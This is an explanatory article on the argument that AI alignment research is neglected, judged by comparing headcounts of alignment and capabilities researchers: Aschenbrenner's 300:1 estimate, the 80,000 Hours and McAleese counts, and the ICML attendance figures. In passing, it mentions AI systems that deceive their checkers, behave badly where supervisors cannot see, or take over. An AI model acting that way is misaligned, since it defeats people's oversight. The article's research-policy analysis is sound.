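# The ratio of alignment researchers to capabilities researchers as an argument from neglectedness

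## The argument and its terms

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. People who think this work is urgent often argue from a headcount, comparing the few hundred researchers who do it with the far larger number who work on making AI more capable. The best-known comparison comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's blog post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Aschenbrenner estimated that the world had 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 or more machine learning researchers. He gave the ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers as about 300:1.

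Both numbers were rough. Aschenbrenner took the 300 from another writer's estimate, which he found plausible on a generous count, and got the 100,000 by scaling up from the attendance at a single conference. He published the post on March 29, 2023, and the field has grown since. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time workers, up from about 300 in 2022.

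The imbalance was smaller inside the companies that train the most capable general models. Aschenbrenner estimated that OpenAI, with roughly 400 staff, had about 7 people on its scalable alignment team, which worked on aligning systems smarter than their supervisors. He guessed that DeepMind had 10 to 20 people doing such work among more than 1,000 staff, and that Anthropic had 20 to 30 people working on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) among somewhat more than 100. That makes about 57 employees per alignment researcher at OpenAI, 50 to 100 or more at DeepMind, and four or five at Anthropic. These figures include employees who do no research, so the number of capabilities researchers per alignment researcher would be lower.

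Capabilities research is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, such as designing a faster way to train a chatbot. Alignment research includes studying whether the chatbot will deceive the people checking its work. "Technical AI safety" usually means alignment research plus some related work. Counts of researchers often use full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one FTE.

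The other terms come from economics and from attempts to compare charitable causes. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, measures it by how many people or dollars already go to the problem. Marginal value is the good that one more person or dollar would do, given the effort the problem already receives.

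Diminishing returns connect the two. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains them with a fruit tree, where people pick the fruit within reach first and each further piece takes more work. The guide also gives the example of expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa, which in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large funders have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Owen Cotton-Barratt applies the idea to AI, saying that the first book on superintelligence matters much more than the 101st.

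### The argument step by step

With the terms in place, the argument has four steps.

1. Few people work on alignment. (A count.)
2. Many people work on capabilities. (A count.)
3. The imbalance shows that alignment is under-resourced. (An inference.)
4. One more alignment researcher is therefore worth a great deal. (An inference.)

Aschenbrenner states both counts and argues at length that alignment needs far more effort. He says less about what one more person would achieve, but some readers drew their own conclusions about that. One commenter on the copy of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* on the forum LessWrong called the 100,000-to-300 comparison a reason for hope, since humanity had not yet really tried. The commenter urged people not yet involved to post their ideas and apply for funding.

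Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, made the argument in 2023, shortly after leaving Google to speak more freely about the risks. At the Collision technology conference, he said that "99 very smart people" were trying to make AI better and "one very smart person" was trying to work out how to stop it from taking over, according to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*. He suggested that governments might encourage the big companies to put comparable resources into the second task. The 99 to 1 ratio was a figure of speech, not based on a count. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he moved directly from the counts to the fourth step of the argument, telling young researchers to look at how many people work on each side and then asking, "Where could you make the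 most impact?"

More counting can correct the first two steps if the counters agree on definitions, but it cannot settle the third, which requires some idea of the right balance. A hospital employs many more nurses than infection-control specialists, but its managers cannot tell from that ratio alone whether to hire another specialist. Hinton's phrase "comparable resources" suggests something near parity. A LessWrong reply to Aschenbrenner implies that even parity might not be enough, because a capabilities researcher succeeds by finding one way to improve a system, while alignment researchers have to find all the ways it might go wrong. Neither remark gives a target ratio, and without one the 300:1 figure, though striking, is hard to interpret.

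The third step also depends on why so few people work on alignment. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* says that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. It gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes research the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve.

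*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes the same worry more precise with an extreme case, in which all donors share the same values, know the facts and send each dollar where it does the most good. These donors would shift money between causes until an extra dollar did equal good in every cause they funded. A small field would then be small because it ran out of good opportunities early, and the causes with no funding would be the worst places to give. Real donors are only partly like this, so a field's small size is still some evidence that extra money would do more good there, but the evidence is weaker the better informed the donors are.

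In 2023, the evidence on whether alignment was short of people or of jobs was thin and mixed. Aschenbrenner wrote that OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers but could find few great ones. If so, the field was short of people, and informed employers had not judged the work to be worthless. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy described applying to DeepMind's scalable alignment team, which had a small, fixed number of jobs and filled them with other people. When jobs are the limit, one more willing person adds little, because someone else would have done the work. A newcomer's value in the fourth step therefore depends on which shortage limits the field.

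### Three claims the ratio supports

People cite the ratio to support three different conclusions: that the alignment field is small in absolute terms, that society has its priorities wrong, and that an extra person in the field does unusual good. The word "neglected" can carry any of these meanings. Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness" for the first, because some people call an area neglected when they mean that it ought to get more. Caspar Oesterheld's *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017) gives three definitions that closely match these conclusions. The first is based on how many people or dollars a problem already gets, the second on whether someone cares about it much more than society does, and the third on whether added resources would make additional promising work possible. Oesterheld argues that the third is what ultimately matters. The other two are easier to measure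 but relevant only as proxies for it.

Each claim can be true when the other two are false. A field can be tiny for good reason. Cotton-Barratt points out that almost nobody works on perpetual motion machines, and nobody should, because the work would get nowhere. Society can also give too little to a cause that is already large, without one more person making any difference. One example, from the discussion beneath *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, is a political campaign, which needs a majority. A campaign with a million supporters may deserve to win but be so far short of a majority that one more supporter changes nothing. And a person can do unusual good in a big field that society funds about right, by being very good at the work. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

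The campaign example is closer to Aschenbrenner's case than it may look. He asked mainly for billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up covid vaccines, rather than for a few more researchers. He likened the existing effort to a few grants for basic vaccine science. If alignment needs a concentrated programme of that size, society could be badly wrong to leave it to 300 people, even though one more researcher working alone would achieve little.

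Cotton-Barratt uses an example about digging for gold to illustrate the difference between what society should do and what one person should do. One patch of ground holds a little gold that is easy to dig, and another holds much more that is harder to reach. The first digger should go to the small patch and the next ten to the large one. Which patch has priority therefore depends on whether the question is about the next person or the whole workforce. He recommends that individuals and small groups ask the first question and that society as a whole ask the second. Hinton's two remarks differ in the same way. At Collision he was talking about how companies and governments should split their effort, while he was talking to students about where they should go themselves.

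80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) explains how a donor can do unusual good when society's priorities are wrong. Suppose the donor cares about some outcome K times as much as society does. Society spreads its money until an extra dollar does equal good, by society's standards, in every area it funds. The donor values this one outcome K times as highly, so by the donor's standards a dollar spent on it does K times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere. Someone who cares ten times as much as the average person about animal suffering should therefore expect about ten times the return from work against it, all else equal.

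The result holds only for opportunities that society almost takes up. Opportunities it has never seriously considered may be arbitrarily bad. A headcount ratio also cannot substitute for K, because K compares how much two parties value the same outcome, while 300:1 compares how many people do two different jobs. A society could care a great deal about alignment and still employ only 300 people on it, because it could not think of anything useful for more people to do.

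### The content of the research

Besides citing the numbers, Aschenbrenner wrote that reading the research had brought the problem home to him. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* identifies supervision as the core difficulty. Developers aligned the chatbots of 2023 mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they approve of. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones, but they cannot train away bad behaviour that they cannot detect. Aschenbrenner's example is a future model that proposes a business plan with so many steps, and so much computer code, that no human can check whether it breaks the law.

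He then gave what he called a stylised and incomplete tour of the field, and found little work that addressed this difficulty directly. He was sceptical of the mathematical work of Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, because progress in deep learning had come from experiments and often from crude tricks. He compared reverse-engineering neural networks to doing particle physics in order to secure a nuclear reactor two hours before it starts up. He considered abstract work on decision theory too far removed from real systems. He thought the most plausible plan was to extend human feedback step by step and use weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, but he called it unambitious and said it should be a fallback.

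If that judgment was right, the 300 overstated the number of people working on what mattered most, and the true shortage was worse than 300:1. A newcomer's value would also depend on which project they chose. Linsefors and Dawn (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argue for judging the neglectedness of particular solutions instead of whole problems, and Aschenbrenner in effect does this within alignment. But his judgment depends on his view that alignment is a machine learning problem which researchers will solve by experiment. One person replying on LessWrong disagreed and called for more mathematical proofs, arguing that experiments on present models cannot show whether a technique will work on later ones built differently. A reader who agrees with that reply would exclude different researchers from the 300.

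Despite his criticism, Aschenbrenner was optimistic. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 20 years at about 5%, which he still considered very high, and he thought alignment was solvable. He saw the lack of progress so far as almost no evidence against this, because the same level and quality of effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. This argument removes one reason for pessimism but does not show that a solution exists, and several LessWrong commenters objected that nobody had evidence of one.

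He was also optimistic because he saw the 100,000 machine learning researchers as a pool of talent that alignment could recruit from as more people came to take the risk seriously. If one in a hundred of them switched, the alignment field would grow from 300 people to 1,300 and the ratio would fall from 333:1 to about 76:1. However, one of the first commenters on LessWrong doubted that alignment was the kind of problem that more money and better machine learning talent could solve.

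## Counting alignment researchers

Most people who count alignment researchers list the organisations in the field, guess how many staff at each do relevant work, and add up the guesses. Later writers have relied heavily on counts by Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours and Stephen McAleese, who published his on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Both arrived at about 400 people for late 2022, of whom about 300 did technical work. Hilton used McAleese's count as one of his inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be.

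### The 80,000 Hours estimate

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents (FTE) were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. He gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical safety research, and the rest worked on governance, strategy and advocacy.

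Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety or on AI strategy and governance, and he included only the time they spent on existential risks. He left out people still training for such work and engineers whose systems might help safety researchers but had another main purpose. He also left out people working on other harms from AI, even if their work might reduce existential risk indirectly.

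Hilton then made the estimate in three ways. For one, he used AI Watch, Issa Rice's database of people and organisations in AI safety. Hilton looked at the number of staff and researchers listed for each organisation and judged how many full-time equivalents did relevant work. He warned that the database might omit some organisations, count some people twice and still list people who had left.

For another method, Hilton adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech, who had added academics outside the dedicated safety organisations. Hilton changed Leech's figure for the relevant share of academic computer science to fit his own rules, and made a similar estimate for other fields. For the remaining method, he took the table of organisations in McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and changed a few categories.

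| Method | Technical FTE: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Adapted from Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

To combine the results, Hilton took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

Technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

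Governance and strategy: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

These add up to 419, or about 400 after rounding, and the technical share is 74%.

The geometric mean suits estimates that are likely to be wrong by some factor, such as two or three, instead of by a fixed number of people. The geometric mean of 100 and 400 is 200, which is twice the lower figure and half the higher one, while their ordinary average is 250. Hilton also assumed that the uncertainty was roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the true number follows a bell curve. The geometric mean fits this assumption because it is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the estimates and converting back. The lognormal assumption also explains why the published interval, 200 to 1,000, extends further above the central estimate of 400 than below it.

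Ordinary averages would have given 348 technical FTE and a total of 458. The treatment of academics makes a larger difference. Without the method adapted from Leech, the geometric mean for technical work would fall from 312 to 229.

Averaging several estimates helps most when their errors differ. Hilton's three methods drew on overlapping lists of organisations, and he applied the same rules to all three. If those rules were too strict or too generous, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

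Hilton separately estimated the number of people in complementary roles, such as support staff, from the ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations in AI Watch. His mean estimate was 770 FTE, which he published as about 800. Including them would triple the size of the field, but his 90% interval for this group ran from 2 to 2,357, so the number is very uncertain.

He spent about two days on the estimate. He thought further work would not change anyone's decisions, since a field of 300 and a field of 400 are both highly neglected. That is reasonable for judging whether the field is small, but a headcount ratio needs more precision because any error in the alignment count also affects the ratio. An interval of 200 to 1,000 allows the ratio to vary by a factor of five, even if the number of capabilities researchers is known exactly.

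### Two figures of 300

Until 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours gave a total of 300. That figure came from a rougher version of the estimate that took Hilton three or four hours. It covered everyone working on existential risk from AI, about 200 of whom did technical research. Hilton said the change to 400 reflected a better estimate rather than notable growth in the field.

McAleese also published an estimate of 300 in 2022, but he counted only technical researchers and put non-technical researchers at another 100. The 80,000 Hours figure of 300, in circulation the same year, covered the whole field, so reading it as a count of technical researchers would overstate that count by half.

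Aschenbrenner's figure of 300 alignment researchers matches McAleese's figure for technical researchers, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* links to McAleese's post. If Aschenbrenner had instead used the 200 technical researchers in the older 80,000 Hours estimate, the ratio to his 100,000 machine learning researchers would have been 500:1 rather than 333:1.

McAleese had also rounded up. His tables add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, or 363 in all, but he reported about 300, 100 and 400. He also gave a conservative order-of-magnitude estimate of around 100 full-time AI safety researchers.

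Other estimates from those years were mostly lower. McAleese found estimates of 50 full-time technical researchers for 2020 and fewer than 100 for 2021, and several estimates between 100 and 200 for 2022. He also found an estimate that 450 people were working on AI safety in 2021 among the roughly 2,000 most engaged members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. This is compatible with the estimate of fewer than 100 for the same year because it includes people who worked on AI safety in any role, not only those who did technical alignment research full time.

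### How McAleese made his counts

For his 2022 count, McAleese made a table with 22 rows, nearly all of them organisations or university research groups. For each he gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and a note on how confident he was. He preferred to use web pages that listed an organisation's researchers. Where he had none, he asked people who worked there, counted the people named on its safety publications or, as a last resort, used LinkedIn. He estimated that DeepMind and OpenAI had 20 technical researchers each, and that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, had 25.

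The largest row was "Other", with 80 people. McAleese counted everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and who did not work at an organisation already in the table. The row includes independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programmes. Hilton's rules excluded people who were still building their skills, so a strict reading of those rules would exclude some of the 80.

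McAleese calculated the range for the technical total, 99 to 558, by adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. If the errors in different rows were unrelated, some would cancel and the true range would be narrower. The wide range makes sense if the most likely error affects every row, such as too loose a definition of safety research.

Readers' corrections substantially changed the 2022 table. McAleese first counted Alignment Forum authors as a separate group, until a commenter pointed out that several of the most prominent ones already appeared under their employers. Another commenter argued that the non-technical total should be about 55 instead of 93, partly because two organisations listed with 15 researchers between them had no full-time non-technical researchers. McAleese deleted both and cut several other entries, but he also raised some figures and added new rows,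 so the total ended at 86.

In September 2025 he repeated the exercise with a much longer list. He searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He then estimated the FTE at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and published research, and described these estimates as intuitive guesses. They added up to 629 technical FTE at 70 organisations, or 604 at 67 after he removed three that had closed or stopped technical work. He counted another 500 FTE at 49 non-technical organisations, for a total of about 1,100.

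Much of the doubling since 2022 was real. Organisations that McAleese dated to 2023 or later account for about 240 FTE, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But about 140 more FTE belonged to groups that, by his dates, already existed in 2022 but were not listed separately in the earlier technical table. The largest was the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTE. Some of these people may have been among the 80 in "Other", but part of the apparent growth came from a more thorough count.

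### Errors and revisions

Readers found several mistakes in the 2025 count as well. Apart Research, a safety research organisation, appeared twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. A commenter wondered whether one row covered the core team and the other volunteers, but McAleese said it was an error and promised to remove the duplicate. The duplicate had inflated the total by about 2% or 6%, depending on which row was wrong.

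Other errors made the count too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI reported that the center had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, while McAleese's table listed 10. The researcher also noted that the table left out many Chinese groups, including some that openly described their work as AI safety.

Several readers thought the figures for companies were too low. McAleese had estimated 30 technical FTE at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had inferred the numbers partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be missing many employees who worked on safety some of the time.

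The non-technical list contained some overcounting. McAleese gave 25 FTE to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre that also covers AI ethics and the humanities. One of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of highly advanced AI, which would be about 6 FTE.

McAleese's estimates for past years have a more serious problem. To draw a growth curve, he assumed that every organisation had always been as big as it was in 2025. DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore contributed 30 safety researchers to that year's total. His method gave about 50 technical FTE for 2015, but a commenter who had been in the field at the time remembered at most 30 people doing such research. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

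The assumption also creates sudden jumps. In one version of his table, the total almost doubles from about 55 in 2015 to about 110 in 2016, because five groups enter that year at their 2025 size.

The early totals are too high, so the growth rate is too low. McAleese's 2025 curve rises by 21% a year. In 2022 he assumed instead that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing to its present size, which gave a curve rising by 28% a year. Neither assumption describes an organisation that grows fast and then levels off, but the 2022 one is closer to how organisations usually develop.

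Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept going up. His 2022 figures implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 figures implied more than 100. The commenter suggested that with each new count McAleese was finding people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the 2025 count would also be missing many people, and the commenter estimated that the true number was 50 to 100% higher. That would raise the count from 604 to between about 900 and 1,200.

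McAleese said he revised the figures because he had found more organisations and had changed the assumption about their past size. The second reason weakens the argument, since assuming constant size raises the figures for 2016 even if the earlier count missed nobody.

The first reason rules out only part of it, and the two tables give a rough idea of how much remains. Adding the 140 or so FTE at groups missing from the 2022 table would raise that year's 277 by about half. This correction is probably too large, because it uses those groups' 2025 sizes and some of their staff may have been in "Other". The two lists therefore support the bottom of the commenter's range better than the top. They can't be used to estimate how many people both missed, such as academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

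### Whether academic research counts

Leech argued in 2020 that academics outside the dedicated field contribute a great deal to alignment. People who called AI safety tiny typically counted a small set of organisations and independent researchers, most of them connected with effective altruism. But other computer scientists were working on related problems, such as robustness (keeping a system reliable when its input is noisy or unusual) and transparency (showing how a system reaches its outputs). Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If even a small share of their work helped with alignment, it could match the output of the dedicated field.

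He calculated the relevant share of academic AI research as follows:

Relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps make much more advanced systems safe.

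To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose there are 90,000 academics, with 90% of their work going into capabilities and 2% into short-term safety. Suppose also that 5% of the capabilities work helps short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety work carries over to advanced systems. The relevant share is then (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1), or 0.65%, equivalent to 585 people. Leech assumed that such academic work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the total to the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers.

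SL appears in both terms, so the estimate is proportional to it. If 30% of short-term safety work carries over instead of 10%, the estimate rises from 117 to 351. If none does, the academic contribution is zero. Leech accepted this, and wrote that the relevance of adjacent work would be close to nothing if short-term and long-term safety were really separate problems. Much of the dispute about his estimate is therefore about whether people can learn how to control very advanced systems by working on today's.

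Critics mostly attacked the 80% discount. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought that people who were trying to do something else would rarely solve alignment's core problems. He credited the dedicated field with about 70% of all valuable safety work, even though far more academics worked on neighbouring topics, and concluded that the discount should be much larger than 80%. Another commenter was unsure how much value was lost when researchers did not have advanced AI in mind. The commenter thought the loss might be as little as 10%, but would not have been very surprised by 98%. In the invented example, a 10% discount makes the 585 academics equivalent to 527 dedicated researchers, and a 98% discount makes them equivalent to 12.

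Leech had tried to check his model by listing nine academic contributions. Shlegeris replied that these came from two decades of work, and that Leech himself rated two results from a single year of the dedicated field's work as more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had happened to come across. That is fair, but then the list does little to support the model. He later summed up his post as "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

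A commenter who worked on introducing AI models into hospital radiology thought Leech had left out a lot of commercial work, because every company using such models had to make them robust. The commenter also judged that at least 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to reveal how models work inside. A count based on the names of research fields would include all of this research.

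Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted Leech's central point but questioned how much it mattered. He argued that nearly every problem benefits from work done for other reasons. General biomedical research, for example, probably produces most of the progress against ageing. Counting indirect work only for AI would therefore make AI look less neglected than other problems for no good reason. Indirect work should lower AI's priority only if AI benefits from it more than other problems do.

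80,000 Hours usually counts only direct work when it measures neglectedness, and accounts for indirect work when it assesses solvability. If most progress comes from indirect work, a large increase in direct work will speed it up less, so the problem scores lower on solvability. Leech replied that the absolute amount of indirect work still mattered, since people planning careers in safety need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them. He did not think his estimate changed the priority of AI safety, because even the enlarged field was very small compared with the investment in capabilities.

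Hilton excluded indirect work in principle but included some academics through his adaptation of Leech's estimate, which is why that method gave a much higher technical figure than the other two. McAleese's 2025 count covers certain university groups by name and leaves out the wider academic contribution. McAleese agreed when the researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI complained that he had really measured the number of people at AI safety organisations. Hilton's 312 and McAleese's 604 therefore do not show how much the field grew, because only Hilton's older figure includes an allowance for academics outside those organisations.

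### Who works directly on alignment

A dispute in 2026 concerned the opposite end of the definition. On 12 June, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) said in *PSA*, a LessWrong post, that almost nobody was working on alignment. They wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of safety researchers were trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

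*PSA* listed only a few exceptions: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a research idea of Paul Christiano's; probably Sequent, a new organisation announced the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered people at universities or working alone. Nguyen and Barnett described most other safety work as indirect, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, policy, and control, which means limiting the damage that a misaligned AI could cause. They did not say that this division of labour was a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment.

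Christiano estimated in the comments that "probably a few hundred people" were doing what he would classify as direct alignment work. He included people who develop better ways to supervise AI systems, study how models generalise from their training, examine their internal workings or probe them for bad behaviour. He expected many lessons from this research to remain important as systems became more powerful. He agreed that researchers had invested much more in incremental improvements than in methods that would work at any level of capability, but thought it was a stretch to say that incremental work was not alignment.

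ARC was the first name on the short list, and Christiano thought it was doing some of the most promising work on methods that scale. He also thought machine learning researchers and policymakers underrated such work. Even so, he considered it a huge mistake to conclude that the incremental research didn't help.

Other readers questioned which research the list counted. It included Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers more easily. One commenter said that debate would not work at every level of capability either, so there was no clear reason to include it and leave out similar research elsewhere. Another pointed out that "aligning superintelligence" could mean finding methods that work for AI of any capability or only for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help to align their successors. The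 second task could be much easier, and more of the existing research would count towards it.

In one reader's reconstruction, the case for the narrow definition rests on two claims. The familiar one is that lessons from present models may not carry over. The other is that researchers who try to align those models will tend to choose methods that work only because the models are weak. Anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to exclude most current research from the count.

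McAleese's 2025 table shows how much the ratio depends on this choice. He gave ARC 4 FTE, and another 8 to the three active groups he classified under agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason and act. Adding all 30 of his technical FTE at Google DeepMind, which is more than Nguyen and Barnett would allow, gives 42. A less drastic rule might exclude only the organisations he classified under evaluations, which would remove 100 FTE, or about a sixth of his total of 604. Using Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100,000 capabilities researchers, the ratio is about 2,400:1 with 42 alignment researchers and about 166:1 with all 604.

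Nguyen and Barnett later changed their title to "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment" and called the original unnecessarily provocative. The new title removes much of the disagreement. Christiano's estimate of a few hundred is better under the usual definition of alignment research, which covers both current and superintelligent systems. It is also compatible with McAleese's 604, which includes evaluators, AI security specialists and others whom Christiano might not count as working directly on alignment. Nguyen and Barnett's narrower count is useful for a different claim, that very few people are working on the hardest version of the problem.

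### The figures of 1,000 and a few thousand

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, in the current 80,000 Hours career guide, gives a higher number, around 1,000 people researching AI alignment and control. A footnote cites McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 (600 technical and 500 non-technical workers) as the source.

The non-technical half does not fit the description. It includes 50 FTE at the European AI Office, which helps regulate AI, and 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group. Their work may well reduce the risks from AI, but it is not research into alignment or control. The figure of 600 matches the guide's wording. Assuming 100,000 capabilities researchers, using 1,000 instead lowers the ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers from 167:1 to 100:1.

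The guide's figure could also be close to the truth if McAleese's count was too low. If he missed half as many technical researchers as he found, the real number in 2025 was about 900. The best-documented count of technical safety researchers is about 600, and there is a good case that it should be higher. A count of people working directly on alignment might be only half as large.

In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gave an even larger estimate, that "a few thousand people" were focusing on the most important risks from AGI. It said that 1,100 might be too low because that figure covered only organisations that explicitly described their work as AI safety. For comparison, it put the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation, at 3,000 to 4,000.

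This estimate covers a much wider set of problems than alignment. 80,000 Hours also worries about small groups using AI to seize power, about AI making biological weapons easier to build, and about how people should treat AI systems whose welfare might matter. Someone who works full-time on one of these problems counts among the few thousand but may do no alignment research. If the total were 3,000, for example, the ratio of Aschenbrenner's 100,000 to that total would be 33:1, about a fifth of the ratio for technical safety researchers alone.

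## Counting capabilities researchers

Aschenbrenner reached his figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers by counting everyone who researches machine learning or AI. He wrote that 30,000 people had attended the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest annual meetings, and judged it plausible that at least 100,000 people worldwide were doing such research. His attendance figure is more than three times the conference's own count, and many machine learning researchers do work that has little to do with the most capable general systems. The 100,000 is still a reasonable, perhaps low, estimate of the whole field, but it is a poor estimate of how many people are advancing frontier AI.

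### The ICML attendance figure

The 30,000 matches the 2021 ICML attendance figure of 29,540 in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. According to a footnote, however, that figure was so high because ICML used the number of session visitors as a proxy for attendees.

In a later fact sheet, ICML (2024) put the 2021 total at 8,863. It reported attendance of 6,483 in 2019, 10,806 in 2020, when the conference went online, and 7,103 in 2022, when people could attend in person again. Attendance was 9,095 in 2024 and far below 30,000 in all five years.

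If ICML did not remove repeat visits from its session figure, someone who opened four online sessions was counted four times. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), which republishes the Stanford data, attributes the 2021 spike to the online format. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the 2020 conference was online too.

Even an accurate count of online attendees measures interest in a conference better than it measures the number of researchers. Online access lets in students and company engineers who would not have paid for a flight. At a 2021 workshop for women in machine learning, part of another large conference, NeurIPS, almost half of survey respondents were PhD students, and a few were in high school. Organisers also counted online audiences in different ways. Stanford HAI reported that one robotics conference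 let people watch its 2020 events for up to three months, which increased its attendance. On the other hand, a count from any single conference leaves out researchers who did not attend.

The estimate of 100,000 researchers from 30,000 attendees implies that about 30% of the world's researchers attended ICML in 2021. Applying that share to ICML's own count of 8,863 attendees gives about 30,000 researchers, which lowers the ratio to 300 alignment researchers to roughly 100:1. But a share of about 9% is just as believable and would give 100,000 researchers, so attendance can't establish the size of the field unless the share is measured.

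Although the attendance figure behind Aschenbrenner's total was wrong, other evidence suggests that the total was about right or too low. Leech's 2020 estimate was about as high, even though it covered only academics. Counts of people who have written AI papers or filed AI patents are higher still.

### Machine learning research outside the frontier

The second step, from machine learning researchers to capabilities researchers, is harder. Taken literally, the definition of capabilities research covers someone who trains a model to find tumours in X-rays. But people who cite the ratio are worried about general systems that humans may be unable to supervise, and a better tumour detector does very little to bring such systems closer. The same is true of much work on robot arms, fraud detection and the mathematical theory of why learning algorithms work.

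ICML 2021 covered a mix of subjects. AIhub's *What's coming up at #ICML2021?* (2021) lists invited talks on drug discovery, snow and ice, molecular science, and decoding speech from the human brain.

Papers at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, were just as varied. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of how much text in peer reviews came from chatbots, sorted ICLR's 2024 papers by subject. It counted 777 papers on generative models, which include chatbots and image generators. Another 312 applied machine learning to physics, chemistry, biology and similar sciences, 133 applied it to neuroscience and cognitive science, and 189 dealt with learning from graphs and other geometric structures. These labels are only a rough guide to who is advancing frontier AI, because a paper on generative models might be about designing better molecules, and one filed under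 general machine learning might describe a way to make large models cheaper to train.

A further 535 papers fell under societal considerations, a category that includes fairness, safety and privacy. Some alignment researchers publish there, so counting all machine learning researchers as capabilities researchers puts some people on both sides of the ratio. This hardly matters in a count of 100,000, where removing 300 alignment researchers changes the ratio from 333:1 to 332:1. It matters much more in a narrow count. If a company had 1,000 researchers and 100 of them worked on alignment, leaving those 100 in the capabilities count would raise its ratio from 9:1 to 10:1.

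### The AI workforce

The broadest counts cover everyone whose job involves AI. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. CSET's previous method, which classified people by occupation alone, would have given nearly 28 million, because it also counted people who only use AI tools at work or whose tasks AI may change.

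To reach the lower figure, CSET's experts read 1,023 American job advertisements and picked out those for jobs that required specialised AI skills and contributed directly to building AI systems. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita combined these examples with more than 60 automatic labelling rules to train a program to sort the rest. In a test on 108 advertisements, 86% of those that the program marked as AI development jobs were marked correctly. The researchers then calculated the share of AI development jobs among the advertisements for each occupation and multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation.

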